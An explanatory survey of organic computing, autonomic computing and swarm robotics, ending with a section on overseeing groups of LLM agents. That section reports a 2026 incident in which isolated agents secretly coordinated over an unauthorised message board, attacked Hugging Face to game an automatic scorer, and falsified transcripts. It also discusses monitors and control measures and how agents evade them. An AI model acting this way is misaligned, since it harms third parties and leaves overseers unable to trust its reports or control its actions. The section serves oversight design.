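A smart camera has a built-in computer that controls where it points. To build a three-dimensional model of a passing object, two cameras have to view it at the same time from different angles. The best setting for one camera then depends on where the other is pointing.

*A Mutual Influence-based Learning Algorithm* (Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner, 2016) reports a simulation in which two of three cameras could see a common area. The network earned 1 point for detecting a new target and 2.5 for a target that several cameras saw together. The cameras used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. The table gives the average performance near the end of 20 runs of 500,000 steps.

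| Version | Performance |
|---|---|
| No cooperation | about 83 |
| Distributed W-Learning, in which neighbours also propose actions | about 96 at best |
| Q-learning with the neighbour's tilt angle added | about 90 |
| Q-learning with the neighbour's pan angle added | about 225 |

The pan angle had also scored highest in the influence test, so the test identified the right input. But the researchers ran the test beforehand, and an engineer with a floor plan could have chosen the same input.

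The 2019 experiments are more demanding because the cameras had to find the influences while they were learning. With three cameras, they eventually did about as well as cameras that had the right inputs from the start, but took longer. In a larger test with six cameras, pillars blocked some of the views, and only five of the 15 pairs could see a common area. Cameras that learned separately reached an average reward of about 2, while those that detected influences reached more than 3. Using 10,000 time steps of data for each test instead of 3,000 made almost no difference.

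The cameras in these tests didn't move, so the results don't show how well the method handles new cameras. *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems* (2014) describes a suitable kind of test, in which cameras join, disappear or move during the simulation. It compares cameras that learn which others are their neighbours with cameras whose neighbours an engineer has set in advance.

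### Data and false alarms

Rudolph and colleagues counted how often the method ranked the camera with the shared view above the isolated one. The table summarises the results for three cameras.

| Objects appear | Camera settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two neighbours | Random | Correct in all 10 runs after a few hundred steps, with most measures |
| On all sides | Random, data unsorted | Influence of pan not found within 2,000 steps |
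| On all sides | Random, data sorted into 32 groups by the other settings | Correct in all 10 runs |
| On all sides | Learned, with at least 66% random actions | Reliable for pan |
| On all sides | Learned, with fewer random actions | About 80% correct for pan with some measures, and unreliable for zoom |

Guessing would be right half the time, so 80 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Even ten correct runs out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

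A ranking is also of little use for detecting false alarms, because one camera always comes first even if none has any influence. The cameras in the six-camera test therefore accepted an influence only if its value exceeded that of a simulated dummy by a set factor. They added one setting at a time and could remove it by averaging what they had learned for its different values, so a false alarm mainly slows down learning.

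The researchers don't give a separate false-alarm rate, which matters because the method needs so many tests. Six cameras with three settings each need 90 tests per round, 60 of them between cameras without a common view. If each of those 60 tests had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 45 per cent of rounds would produce at least one. A thousand such cameras would need about three million tests per round. Testing one neighbour after another spreads out the work but delays the discovery of real influences.

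### When a correlation isn't an influence

Random actions help prevent coincidences from being mistaken for connections. Suppose two unconnected machines both switch between settings 1 and 2 at every step, and machine A earns 0.5 with setting 1 and 0.8 with setting 2. B's setting then predicts A's reward perfectly, although B has no effect on it. If one machine occasionally fails to switch, at random, B's setting no longer predicts A's reward.

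But a camera that acts at random two-thirds of the time isn't doing its job. Rudolph and colleagues suggest discarding non-random data until 66 per cent of the remaining actions are random. If only 5 per cent of the camera's actions are random, it takes 132,000 steps to collect such a sample of 10,000. The 66 per cent isn't a general minimum, because one measure, a form of mutual information for continuous data, detected the influence of pan perfectly even with few random actions.

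A hidden common cause can also make the method detect an influence that doesn't exist. When a train arrives, a station camera turns towards the exit, and a shop camera outside suddenly sees more people. The shop camera's reward then depends statistically on the station camera's angle, even if the two never view the same person. Moving the station camera at random would reveal the mistake, but the shop can't order this. Recording train arrivals and grouping the data by them would also help, but someone would first have to recognize trains as a possible cause.

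The measurement can also miss a real influence. If a neighbour never changes its settings, its measured influence is zero, however much it matters. For example, a takeover rule that has been the same for years would go unnoticed until it caused an outage.

Some influences take time to appear, so Rudolph (2020), in *Mutual Influences in Self-adaptive and Autonomously Learning Systems*, also compares rewards with other systems' earlier settings. He tested this on a simulated factory and reports that the method found all the influences in his applications. But each additional delay adds tests. With delays of 0 to 20 steps, the 60 irrelevant tests in the camera network become 1,260, and a 1 per cent error rate would produce about 13 false alarms per round.

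### Several learners and several owners

If camera A waits to see where camera B points before choosing its own direction, B can't also wait for A. Rudolph and colleagues therefore require that the chain of waiting never forms a circle. Cameras with a common view influence each other, so one of them has to choose before it knows the other's choice. Larger groups need an order of precedence, which is easy to impose within one company but not between competitors.

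Learning also makes the measurements go out of date. Once B has changed its behaviour, the influence A relies on may have weakened or reversed. A then adapts, which changes the conditions for B. Eckl warns that this mutual adaptation can easily lead to uncontrollable oscillation, as with the sensors that kept switching relays together. Letting only one system adapt at a time can help.

Two systems can still have conflicting goals after detecting that one influences the other. If the station wants to watch its exit and the shop wants a second view of its entrance, they may disagree about the station camera's angle even when both know exactly how it affects the shop. Sharing the data can also be a problem, because a camera that publishes its angle reveals its blind spots. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that a system could share its rewards instead and let the other system calculate the influence.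 This also reduces network traffic, but it requires a trusted partner that is willing to do the calculation.

Responsibility is just as hard to divide. In a failure like Skype's, each company can show that its own software worked as intended. The history each observer keeps would help investigators only if the owners had agreed to release it and to synchronise their systems' clocks. They would also have to agree beforehand who may disconnect a system during a failure, and who bears the cost if disconnecting it was a mistake.

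## Comparison with autonomic computing and swarm engineering, and the programme's legacy

Autonomic computing and swarm engineering address much the same problem as organic computing but put control in different places. Autonomic computing, which IBM launched in 2001, attaches a manager to every component. Swarm engineering gives simple robots local rules and uses no supervisor.

### A manager for every component

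IBM was worried about the effort of running large computer systems. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes data centres full of equipment from different vendors, with hundreds of settings that few people knew how to tune. Merging two systems could take expert programmers months. The paper proposes software that manages itself according to its administrators' goals, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates heart rate without conscious effort.

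Autonomic computing systems are built from autonomic elements. Each consists of a managed element, such as a database or a printer, and an autonomic manager. The manager monitors the managed element, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it, using shared knowledge in all four steps. Engineers call this cycle the MAPE-K loop.

In one of the article's examples, an accounting system installs five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system reverts to its old version. Another element then uses log files and the dependencies between the modules to identify which of the three caused the fault, and reports it to a developer.

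The parts of the loop correspond closely to those of the observer/controller architecture:

| Autonomic computing | Organic computing |
|---|---|
| Managed element | System under observation and control |
| Monitor | Monitor and pre-processor |
| Analyse | Data analyser, predictor and aggregator |
| Plan | Action selector, and the adaptation module if no rule fits |
| Execute | Commands from the controller |
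| Knowledge | Log file, rule map and simulation model |

*Comparison of Self-Aware and Organic Computing Systems* (Gill, 2018) describes the loop as an observer/controller architecture. The two designs are most alike when every component has its own observer and controller, as each car does at the simulated crossing.

*Special Issue on Organic Computing* describes organic computing as broader than autonomic computing, on the grounds that autonomic computing takes only the nervous system as its model and applies it only to computing services. This is a little unfair to Kephart and Chess, who also compare their systems to ant colonies and economies and treat emergent behaviour as central to the problem.

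The two approaches differ more clearly in what the supervisor monitors. An organic observer can compute an emergence value for 200 sensors at once, while an autonomic manager monitors its own element and that element's suppliers and customers. Kephart and Chess expected the whole system's behaviour to come largely from interactions between elements, but they had no practical method for designing it. Some elements could act as sentinels that monitor others, which would bring the design closer to organic computing.

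The two fields also differ on how separate the supervisor should be. In organic computing, the working system must be able to run without it. In autonomic computing, Kephart and Chess expected the boundary between manager and managed element to blur over time and perhaps disappear. An element built that way might be more efficient, but it could not keep running with its manager switched off.

They also suggest testing a new element by running it alongside a trusted one that does the same job, because no test system can match the size of a real one. This avoids the errors of a simulator, but it suits software better than machinery, because two accounting programs can process the same invoices but two signal plans can't control the same junction at once.

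Elements make agreements and can penalise or replace a partner that breaks them. This gives some control over each relationship but little assurance about the whole system. Kephart and Chess warn that when many elements learn at once, nothing guarantees that they will stabilise, and researchers had already observed instabilities. Administrators can also choose the wrong goal. Automation reduces the number of human errors but magnifies the effect of the rest, and an attacker who alters a policy can do far more damage than in an ordinary system.

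### Local rules and no supervisor

A robot swarm is a group of robots that sense and communicate only locally and have no global information, according to IRIDIA, a research laboratory in Brussels. The designer writes the rules for a single robot, and the group's behaviour emerges from the robots' interactions with one another and their surroundings.

*Swarm robotics* (Brambilla et al., 2013) defines swarm engineering as a discipline that seeks systematic procedures for every stage of a swarm's life, from modelling and design to operation and maintenance. Alan Winfield, with Harper and Nembrini, had argued for such a discipline in the mid-2000s.

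The hard part is deriving the individual rules from the desired group behaviour. A designer can guess rules, then simulate and adjust them, or use a genetic algorithm to search for them. Either way, the evidence that the rules work comes mostly from simulations and trials, so it covers only the conditions tested.

Researchers often assumed that swarms are robust by nature because no single robot is indispensable. *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) tested this assumption with ten small robots that had to reach an infrared beacon together.

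### Broken robots that hold back the rest

Each of the ten robots can detect whether the beacon's light reaches it or another robot blocks it, but not where the beacon is. A robot turns away from neighbours that come too close, and turns towards the centre of the group if it hasn't had to avoid another robot for 2.5 seconds. Robots in the light keep a slightly larger distance from their neighbours than robots in the shade. This difference makes the group drift towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. The effect requires at least five robots.

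Bjerknes and Winfield then disabled some of the robots and measured how long the others needed to leave them behind, in ten runs per case. This would take 328 seconds on average if failures did not slow the group. It took 387 seconds with one completely dead robot and 453 seconds with two. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

A robot with broken motors but working infrared signals was much worse. The others still treated it as a member of the group and kept turning back towards it, so it acted as an anchor. The group needed 879 seconds to get away from one such robot. With two, the group reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and sometimes left up to three healthy robots behind in those runs.

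To estimate what happens in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield use a model in which a swarm of N robots works as long as at least k of them do. If M is the average time before a robot fails, each robot is still working at time t with probability s = e^(−t/M). The reliability of the swarm is

R = Σ C(N, i) sⁱ (1 − s)^(N−i),

summed from i = k to N, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. They took M to be eight hours, from another group's records of 13 robots. If any five of the ten robots are enough, R is still above 99 per cent after 100 minutes but only about 70 per cent after 300.

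This version ignores the anchoring effect. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to go before all of it has passed a broken robot, so in the model the time needed to break free is proportional to N, at 87.9 seconds per robot. Bjerknes and Winfield also assume that the swarm can cope with broken motors in at most 10 per cent of its robots. R is then the probability that no more than 10 per cent fail in the time the swarm takes to break free of one broken robot. The table applies their formula to four swarm sizes.

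| Robots | Time to break free | R if robots fail after 8 hours on average | R if robots fail after 24 hours on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 80 | 117 minutes | below 0.01 | 0.83 |

Adding robots therefore makes this swarm less reliable, though better robots help a great deal. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiments covered only one swarm size. If a swarm could tolerate 20 per cent of its robots failing, R would be 0.96 for 40 robots and would fall to about 0.5 at roughly 75. R would still decline as the swarm grew, because larger swarms have more failures and take longer to recover from each one.

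The model also assumes that every failure is of the worst kind. A swarm would do better if its robots only failed completely, or if each robot could do the job alone, so that the swarm didn't depend on a minimum number working together. The result is a counterexample to the belief that swarms are automatically robust, but it doesn't show that all swarms are fragile.

Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need something like an immune system, in which robots detect faulty neighbours and limit their influence. This would bring back observation and control, but spread across the robots. A partly broken robot is hard to detect because much of its behaviour still looks normal. A more recent proposal is to act before the fault becomes serious. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that resolving gradual faults early worked at least as well as reacting to them in almost all the cases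 tested, but still describes the risk of failure as a significant barrier to using autonomous robots in the field.

### Choosing among the three

| | Autonomic computing | Organic computing | Swarm engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where control sits | In a manager attached to each component | In the parts, with a supervisor at one or more levels | In each robot's local rules |
| What the designer specifies | Policies, and how components make agreements | Goals, limits and what the supervisor may change | The rules for a single robot |
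| What the designer can guarantee | Some properties of each component, but not that many learning components will settle down | That no new configuration breaks a checked condition, if the sensor data are correct | Usually only a success rate under tested conditions |
| What it suits | Data centres and business software | Systems whose collective behaviour could do harm | Many cheap, similar robots with poor communication |

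A designer could begin by considering what happens when one part malfunctions. If a faulty database affects only the programs that use it, a manager for each component may be enough. If the parts can cause one another to malfunction, like the overloaded relays in the forest, someone has to measure the whole network.

It also matters whether a supervisor could reach the parts. Robots searching a collapsed building may have no radio link to the outside, so they need rules that work without one. Their owner must also be able to accept losing some of them.

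Finally, some configurations may have to be impossible, such as a green light in all four directions. Neither a policy nor a well-tested swarm rule is enough to ensure this, so the system needs a fixed safety mechanism or a separate checker, whichever approach controls the rest.

Designers can also combine the approaches. In the forest network, each sensor could manage its own battery, a simple local rule could keep messages moving if the gateway fails, and an observer could watch for chains of dying relays.

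### What 12 million euros paid for

*Seminal Projects* reports that the German priority programme received about 12 million euros for 18 projects. The DFG's record lists twenty, perhaps because it also counts some that ran for only part of the time. With 18 projects, the average is about 670,000 euros each, or 110,000 a year over six years. That is enough to fund one or two researchers per project but too little to rebuild a city's traffic lights, so it is not surprising that much of the work ended in simulations.

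Some of the programme's methods continued to be used and developed after its funding ended. Frost and Nieße were still using observers and controllers in 2026 to study attacks on energy systems. The learning methods behind Organic Traffic Control led to further research on how to fill knowledge gaps in XCS. Uwe Brinkschulte's artificial hormone system for distributing tasks among processors has probably had the clearest line of development.

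The hormone system was part of the Digital On-Demand Computing Organism project. According to the final report in the DFG's *Digital On-Demand Computing Organism* (2008), the researchers tested the system in a simulator and built a hardware prototype with four processing cells. They left the comparison with conventional computers to a later project, so the first phase showed only that the design was feasible.

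*Technical Report: Artificial DNA* (Brinkschulte, 2018) describes the next step after the hormone system, which can assign tasks to processors but still needs an engineer to specify the tasks and which processors suit them. Artificial DNA stores a plan of the whole system in every processor. Each line of the plan names a basic element, such as a sensor or a feedback controller, its settings, and the element that receives its output. A line takes 64 bits, so one kilobyte holds 128 lines, and most plans are smaller than that. When the system starts, each processor reads the plan and calculates how well it could run each element, and the hormone system then distributes the work.

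In a conventional car, the anti-lock brakes run on one control unit with one backup, and the driver loses them if both fail. With artificial DNA, any remaining processor could take over the affected elements. If too few processors remain, the system drops spare copies first and then the least important functions. The approach doesn't help if a brake sensor or its cable breaks, and a mistake in the artificial DNA would be in every processor.

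*Seminal Projects* lists three later research programmes that organic computing inspired or was directly connected to. One is OC-Trust, which produced the Trusted Desktop Grid. Another is invasive computing, in which a program spreads to neighbouring processors when it has a lot of parallel work and withdraws when it has finished. The third deals with faults, performance losses and higher power consumption in new generations of chips. Jörg Henkel and Andreas Herkersdorf took part in the organic computing programme and later helped to start the last two, but this overlap in people doesn't prove that the later programmes depended on the earlier ideas.

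### A small field that is still active

Organic computing has continued mainly as an academic community. Jörg Hähner holds a chair in the subject at the University of Augsburg. Some researchers, including Anthony Stein and Sven Tomforde, have also worked under the newer label "lifelike computing systems".

The field's doctoral colloquium gives some idea of its size. *Doctoral Dissertation Colloquium 2023* contains contributions from all nineteen participants, and *Doctoral Dissertation Colloquium 2024* came out in May 2025. The Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Call for Papers and Participation* (2025) announced the 13th colloquium for April 2025 in Kiel, alongside a conference on computer architecture. The conference also planned a special track on organic computing, according to the society's mailing list (2025). The society's call for 2026 announced the 14th for June in Erlangen.

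The same call also covers autonomic computing, self-aware systems and trustworthy systems. This could mean that organic computing has spread into neighbouring fields, or that it is now too small to fill a meeting by itself.

### Absorbed or overlooked

Many of organic computing's ideas are now common in other fields, where engineers build systems that monitor themselves, adapt at run time and limit what a learning component may do. The programme can be seen as a success in this sense, although its ideas are now used without its name.

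The programme's influence is hard to trace because similar ideas often have separate origins. Kephart and Chess's article, published in January 2003, the same year as the German position paper, already covered self-healing, goals set by people, the problem of emergent behaviour and the risk that learners destabilise one another. A company that uses these ideas today may have taken them from IBM, from control engineering or from its own experience. Methods more specific to organic computing, such as entropy measures of emergence or corridors with a verified checker, are stronger candidates for the programme's influence.

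Work by the programme's own researchers suggests that industry took little notice of organic computing. In 2010, *Special Issue on Organic Computing* described its papers' reliance on simulations as a sign that the field's methods were still in their infancy, and mentioned practical use without giving examples. A year later, Prothmann's traffic controller had still not had a field trial, although cities had been using other adaptive signals for years. The later research on trust and power plants also relied on simulations.

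Autonomic computing had the advantage here of a large company's backing. *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005), a talk by IBM Research, reports that several vendors were already building components with IBM's toolset. The talk doesn't name the vendors or say whether the components worked well, so it is only modest evidence of success, though of a kind that a list of research projects can't provide.

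Industrial use may also be hard to see, because companies rarely publish how their controllers work and engineers who trained in the programme may use its methods under other names. Tracing patents, software or former project members to particular products would be a better test than searching product literature for the term "organic computing".

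## Overseeing populations of AI agents

Organic computing engineers tested their methods on sensors, traffic lights and simulated animals. Companies now run large groups of AI agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and carries out the steps of a task using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Like the relays in the forest network, these agents can form patterns that nobody programmed into any individual agent. Researchers have applied a few of organic computing's methods directly to such agents. Other parallels are less certain because they are inferred from very different systems.

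### Preferences that appear only in groups

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent saw its last five games in its prompt but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

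The whole group settled on one letter with all four models tested, and did so within 15 rounds for three of them. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Nobody had asked for a common letter, so this is emergence in the sense used in organic computing, though that link is an inference.

The groups also developed preferences that their members did not have at the start. In a version with only the letters Q and M, an agent without any memory chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is too close to half to count as a preference. By the third game, the figure was 56.3 per cent. Nearly four-fifths of the rise above 50 per cent came from agents treating the letters differently after failures. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. Each agent that plays M then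 makes M a better choice for its partners. Tests of a single new agent, however many, would not have revealed the group's preference.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to find out how many it takes to overturn a convention. It took between 2 and 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest figure, a single agent in a group of 48, isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers gave that model a larger group and a shorter memory.

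Critics objected that the models might simply be repeating what their training data contain about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the study but accepts that more work is needed. The dispute matters less to an overseer, who has to deal with the group's preference wherever it came from, than to theories of how conventions arise.

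Group size also changes the result. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction can strengthen individual biases, create new ones or override them, and that the effect of group size is non-linear. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority in groups of 20 to 500. The majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly with group size, while the agents' own bias tended to matter less. A trial with 20 agents may therefore underestimate how easily 500 agents will conform to a bad choice.

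### Measuring whether agents coordinate

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied Rosas and colleagues' measure of emergence to LLM agents. In his experiment, ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others are playing, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

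Identical agents do badly at this. If ten agents all guess the same whole number, the total is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 303. They also raise or lower their guesses together, so the total swings back and forth, much as the sensors kept switching relays. The agents need to take different roles without talking to one another.

Riedl found that adding a short instruction to a prompt changed how groups of GPT-4.1 agents coordinated. The study compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each. The first contained only the rules, the second gave each agent a persona with an occupation and personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The current guesses of three agents, taken together, helped predict the group's later error only when the prompt included this instruction. The agents also differed more consistently from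 one another with this prompt.

The change did not make the groups significantly more successful. Riedl found that groups succeeded more when their agents both shared a direction and contributed different information, but neither was enough alone. Coordination can therefore increase without improving performance on the task.

The measure would also work poorly as an alarm. For the version that compares the whole with its parts, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups gave a significant result at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone should produce about 5 per cent. The evidence for emergence became strong only when Riedl combined hundreds of groups, whereas an overseer usually has one. He also had to sort the guesses into two bins because the games were short. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that such tests should support any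 claim that a group of agents is more than its parts. That is reasonable for research, but live supervision needs a quicker method.

### 1,200 agents that should have worked alone

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

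No person had ordered the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. The agents were trying to use Hugging Face's data to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

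The agents divided the labour, with some looking for weaknesses and others coordinating. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. The agents developed signals for pausing or vetoing an action, but they also interfered with one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined it. Some agents refused because they considered the attack unethical.

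METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the inquiry. They used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the activity. The counts are therefore approximate, but the overall findings are based on messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain such events as an epidemic in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. One agent deviates by accident, others adopt its strategy, and the group gets out of control if the strategy spreads faster than anyone corrects it. Suppose each deviating agent persuades 0.5 others an hour and overseers correct 30 per cent of deviating agents an hour. Each deviating agent then persuades an average of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, others before overseers correct it, so the strategy spreads. Halving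 the contacts or doubling the rate of correction lowers this number to 0.83, which is below 1, so the outbreak dies out. Wu and colleagues recommend both reducing contacts and speeding up correction.

### Permissions as a corridor

For AI agents, the counterpart of the Augsburg group's invariant is a rule that every action must use only the tools and data permitted for the agent's task. A separate program can check this before the action takes place.

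Several designs from 2026 take a similar approach, starting from the autonomic loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) inserts a validation step between planning and execution, run by a fixed program separate from the planner. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026), LLM agents propose security measures for networked devices, and a deterministic program makes the final choice. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) checks the actions of robots and other physical agents against a stored policy. The resemblance to the production cell's result checker is an inference, but it is close, because in both cases a strict checker decides whether to accept what a free search proposes.

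Checking each agent separately isn't enough. Suppose one agent may read customer records and another may send emails. Neither breaks a rule, but if they can exchange messages, the records can leave the company. The invariant therefore has to cover paths as well as single actions, for example by ruling out any chain of messages from an agent with private data to an agent with outside access. A program can check this quickly for 100 agents if it has a complete list of the channels, but OpenAI's agents used a channel that nobody had listed.

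Rules about meaning are much harder to check. A checker can establish whether an agent opened a file, but not reliably whether it did so "to complete its task". The corridor can therefore limit what agents do without ensuring that they use their permissions for the right purpose.

Giving agents some freedom within the corridor may improve the result. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of organising 4 to 256 agents on 25,000 tasks. The best method fixed the order in which agents worked but let them choose their own roles, and it did better than both central control and full autonomy.

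A safety rule can also create a new pattern. In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), LLMs drive simulated cars in a line. Small differences between their decisions trigger sharp braking by the safety layer, and the braking grows into instability along the whole line. The effect may differ outside a single line of traffic, but a designer who adds an automatic limit to a group of agents should retest the group with the limit in place.

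### What an observer can count

The observer for a group of agents could measure message volume, the similarity of their texts, and the overlap between their tasks. Using these measures as a fingerprint is an inference from organic computing. The July incident suggests that simple counts can reveal a lot. The 1,200 agents were isolated and should have sent each other no messages, but they sent almost 60 each.

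Task overlap would also have changed. Suppose agents at first divide their work evenly among 100 targets, but later devote 60 per cent of it to one target and spread the rest evenly over the other 99. The entropy falls from 6.64 to 3.62 bits, and the relative emergence value rises from 0 to about 0.45. METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the board's messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had many different tasks.

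Similarity is harder to interpret, because copies of one model write alike even if they have never interacted. The right baseline is a set of copies doing the same tasks in isolation.

All three measures depend on sorting texts into bins, which is much harder than sorting chickens by position. Two agents can describe the same plan in different words or use the same words for different plans. An overseer can have another LLM classify the messages, but METR's classifier missed several cases of tampering. A high value also doesn't show whether the pattern is harmful. A good repair team and the group that attacked Hugging Face would both score high on coordination. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) adds that groups with similar cooperative results can react differently to disruption, depending on whether their cooperation is sustained by shared expectations, learning or the choice of partners.

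Agents have one advantage over chickens, which is that people can question them. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) suggests studying groups of agents through the texts they leave behind. But agents can also respond to being observed, which Richter's birds could not. In July, many agents worked on ways to falsify their transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, though METR found only small tests. OpenAI's version of the evaluation did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, so they changed their behaviour because of an observer they only believed was there.

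The observer should therefore take its data from systems the agents can't alter and compare that data with what the agents report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, notes that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, but an overseer can't count on that in the next case.

### Instructions, links and tools

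Richter's three levers were local rules, structure and environment. For AI agents, the closest equivalents are instructions, communication links and access to tools. This mapping is an inference, but there is some direct evidence about each lever.

Instructions are the easiest to change. OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, and the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The test changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough in a large group. If 1 per cent of 20,000 agents would otherwise start something harmful, the reduction would cut their number from 200 to two, and it took only one agent to set up the main message board.

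Cutting links between agents slows the spread of a strategy without stopping their work, but overseers also have to address the cause. In July, OpenAI rebuilt a server for unrelated reasons, which erased an earlier message board. By 8 July an agent had set up a new board, because the agents, their tasks and the weakness they used were largely unchanged.

Removing tool access is the most reliable control, since an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, but it also disrupts honest work the most. In the flock, badly timed noise killed more birds than it saved, and a group of agents can also react badly to an intervention. If the overseer blocks a tool that 50 agents need, all 50 may look for a workaround at once. OpenAI found that some agents took greater risks the longer they worked on a task they could not solve. A restriction should therefore come with a permitted way to stop, such as reporting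 the task as impossible.

*MAS-Gate* (2026) trains a separate model, called an editor, to choose interventions based on the observed state of a group of agents. The editor can have an agent repeat a step or change the order of work. It resembles a learning controller in organic computing, except that it is itself an LLM. If it comes from the same model family as the agents, it may miss the same errors they do.

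### Trials in a sandbox

Organic computing systems test new rules in a simulator before using them. This is partly easier for AI agents than for chickens or drivers, because the real agents can take part in the test. The hard part is simulating their surroundings, including websites, customers and other companies' agents. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes closed "sandbox economies" in which agents trade only with one another, and suggests that high-risk industries might require agents to prove themselves there first. The July incident is a warning about such trials, because it happened during a test in an environment that its designers believed was closed. A trial of capable agents therefore needs its own observer, and should use no equipment that would do harm if containment failed.

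Rare failures are also hard to find this way. If 1,000 trial runs produce no incident, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, 100 agents doing 20 tasks each per day would cause an average of six incidents a day. Runs with single agents are even weaker evidence of how a group will behave. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites reviews that found that isolated tests poorly predict a population's behaviour.

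### Trust records for copies

In *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, Darabi, Naik and colleagues give every LLM agent an autonomic loop and a trust value for each of its partners. The value is T = α/(α + β), where α grows mainly after safe interactions and β after dangerous ones. Agents then average their opinions with those of randomly chosen peers. Running on GPT-4o, the design scored 88.5 on a programming benchmark, compared with 82.6 for the best rival.

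The formula gives old interactions as much weight as recent ones, which helps the cunning agents of the Trusted Desktop Grid. Suppose α and β both start at 1, and each clear case adds about 1 to one of them. After 50 safe interactions, T is about 0.98, and ten attacks later it is still about 0.82. Plain averaging is also risky, because if an agent rates a cheat at 0.2 and a dishonest peer reports 1.0, an equal average gives 0.6.

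When many agents run on copies of one model, the same flaw can affect all of them. *The CASE Framework* calls this risk monoculture, and Kantert's grid did not have it. Greenblatt reports that one internal model was responsible for most of the July activity, while the other model involved accounted for roughly 5 per cent. Suppose three reviewers each overlook 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, a majority overlooks a fault in 2.8 per cent of cases, but if they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10 per cent.

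New identities are also easy to create, since starting another copy of an agent takes moments. A trust record should therefore be tied to the model version, its instructions, its task and the responsible owner, never to a name alone. If one copy does something dangerous, the trust records of all copies should be downgraded.

It also matters who gives the ratings. In the grid, agents rated one another for finished work, which was what the designers wanted. On the message board, the agent that did the most to organise the cheating might well have earned the best reputation. In July, one agent hesitated to attack, then went ahead because a peer had given it permission. Trust between agents can't replace a list of who may give instructions, and OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

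### When the supervisor stops

In organic computing, the working system must keep running if its supervisor fails. This rule is right for traffic lights, but may be wrong for agents that can do serious harm. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but the monitors weren't running on the July evaluations. The problem there was that the agents carried on without a supervisor, as the rule requires.

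OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had improved the monitors with the incident in mind, so the estimate is probably too favourable. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

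It is therefore safer for powerful agents to pause when the observer goes silent. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so every task needs points at which it can stop safely. An agent's effects may also continue after its run is ended. In July, for example, some agents had arranged for information to reach the board after they had finished.

### Two wider accounts of the risk

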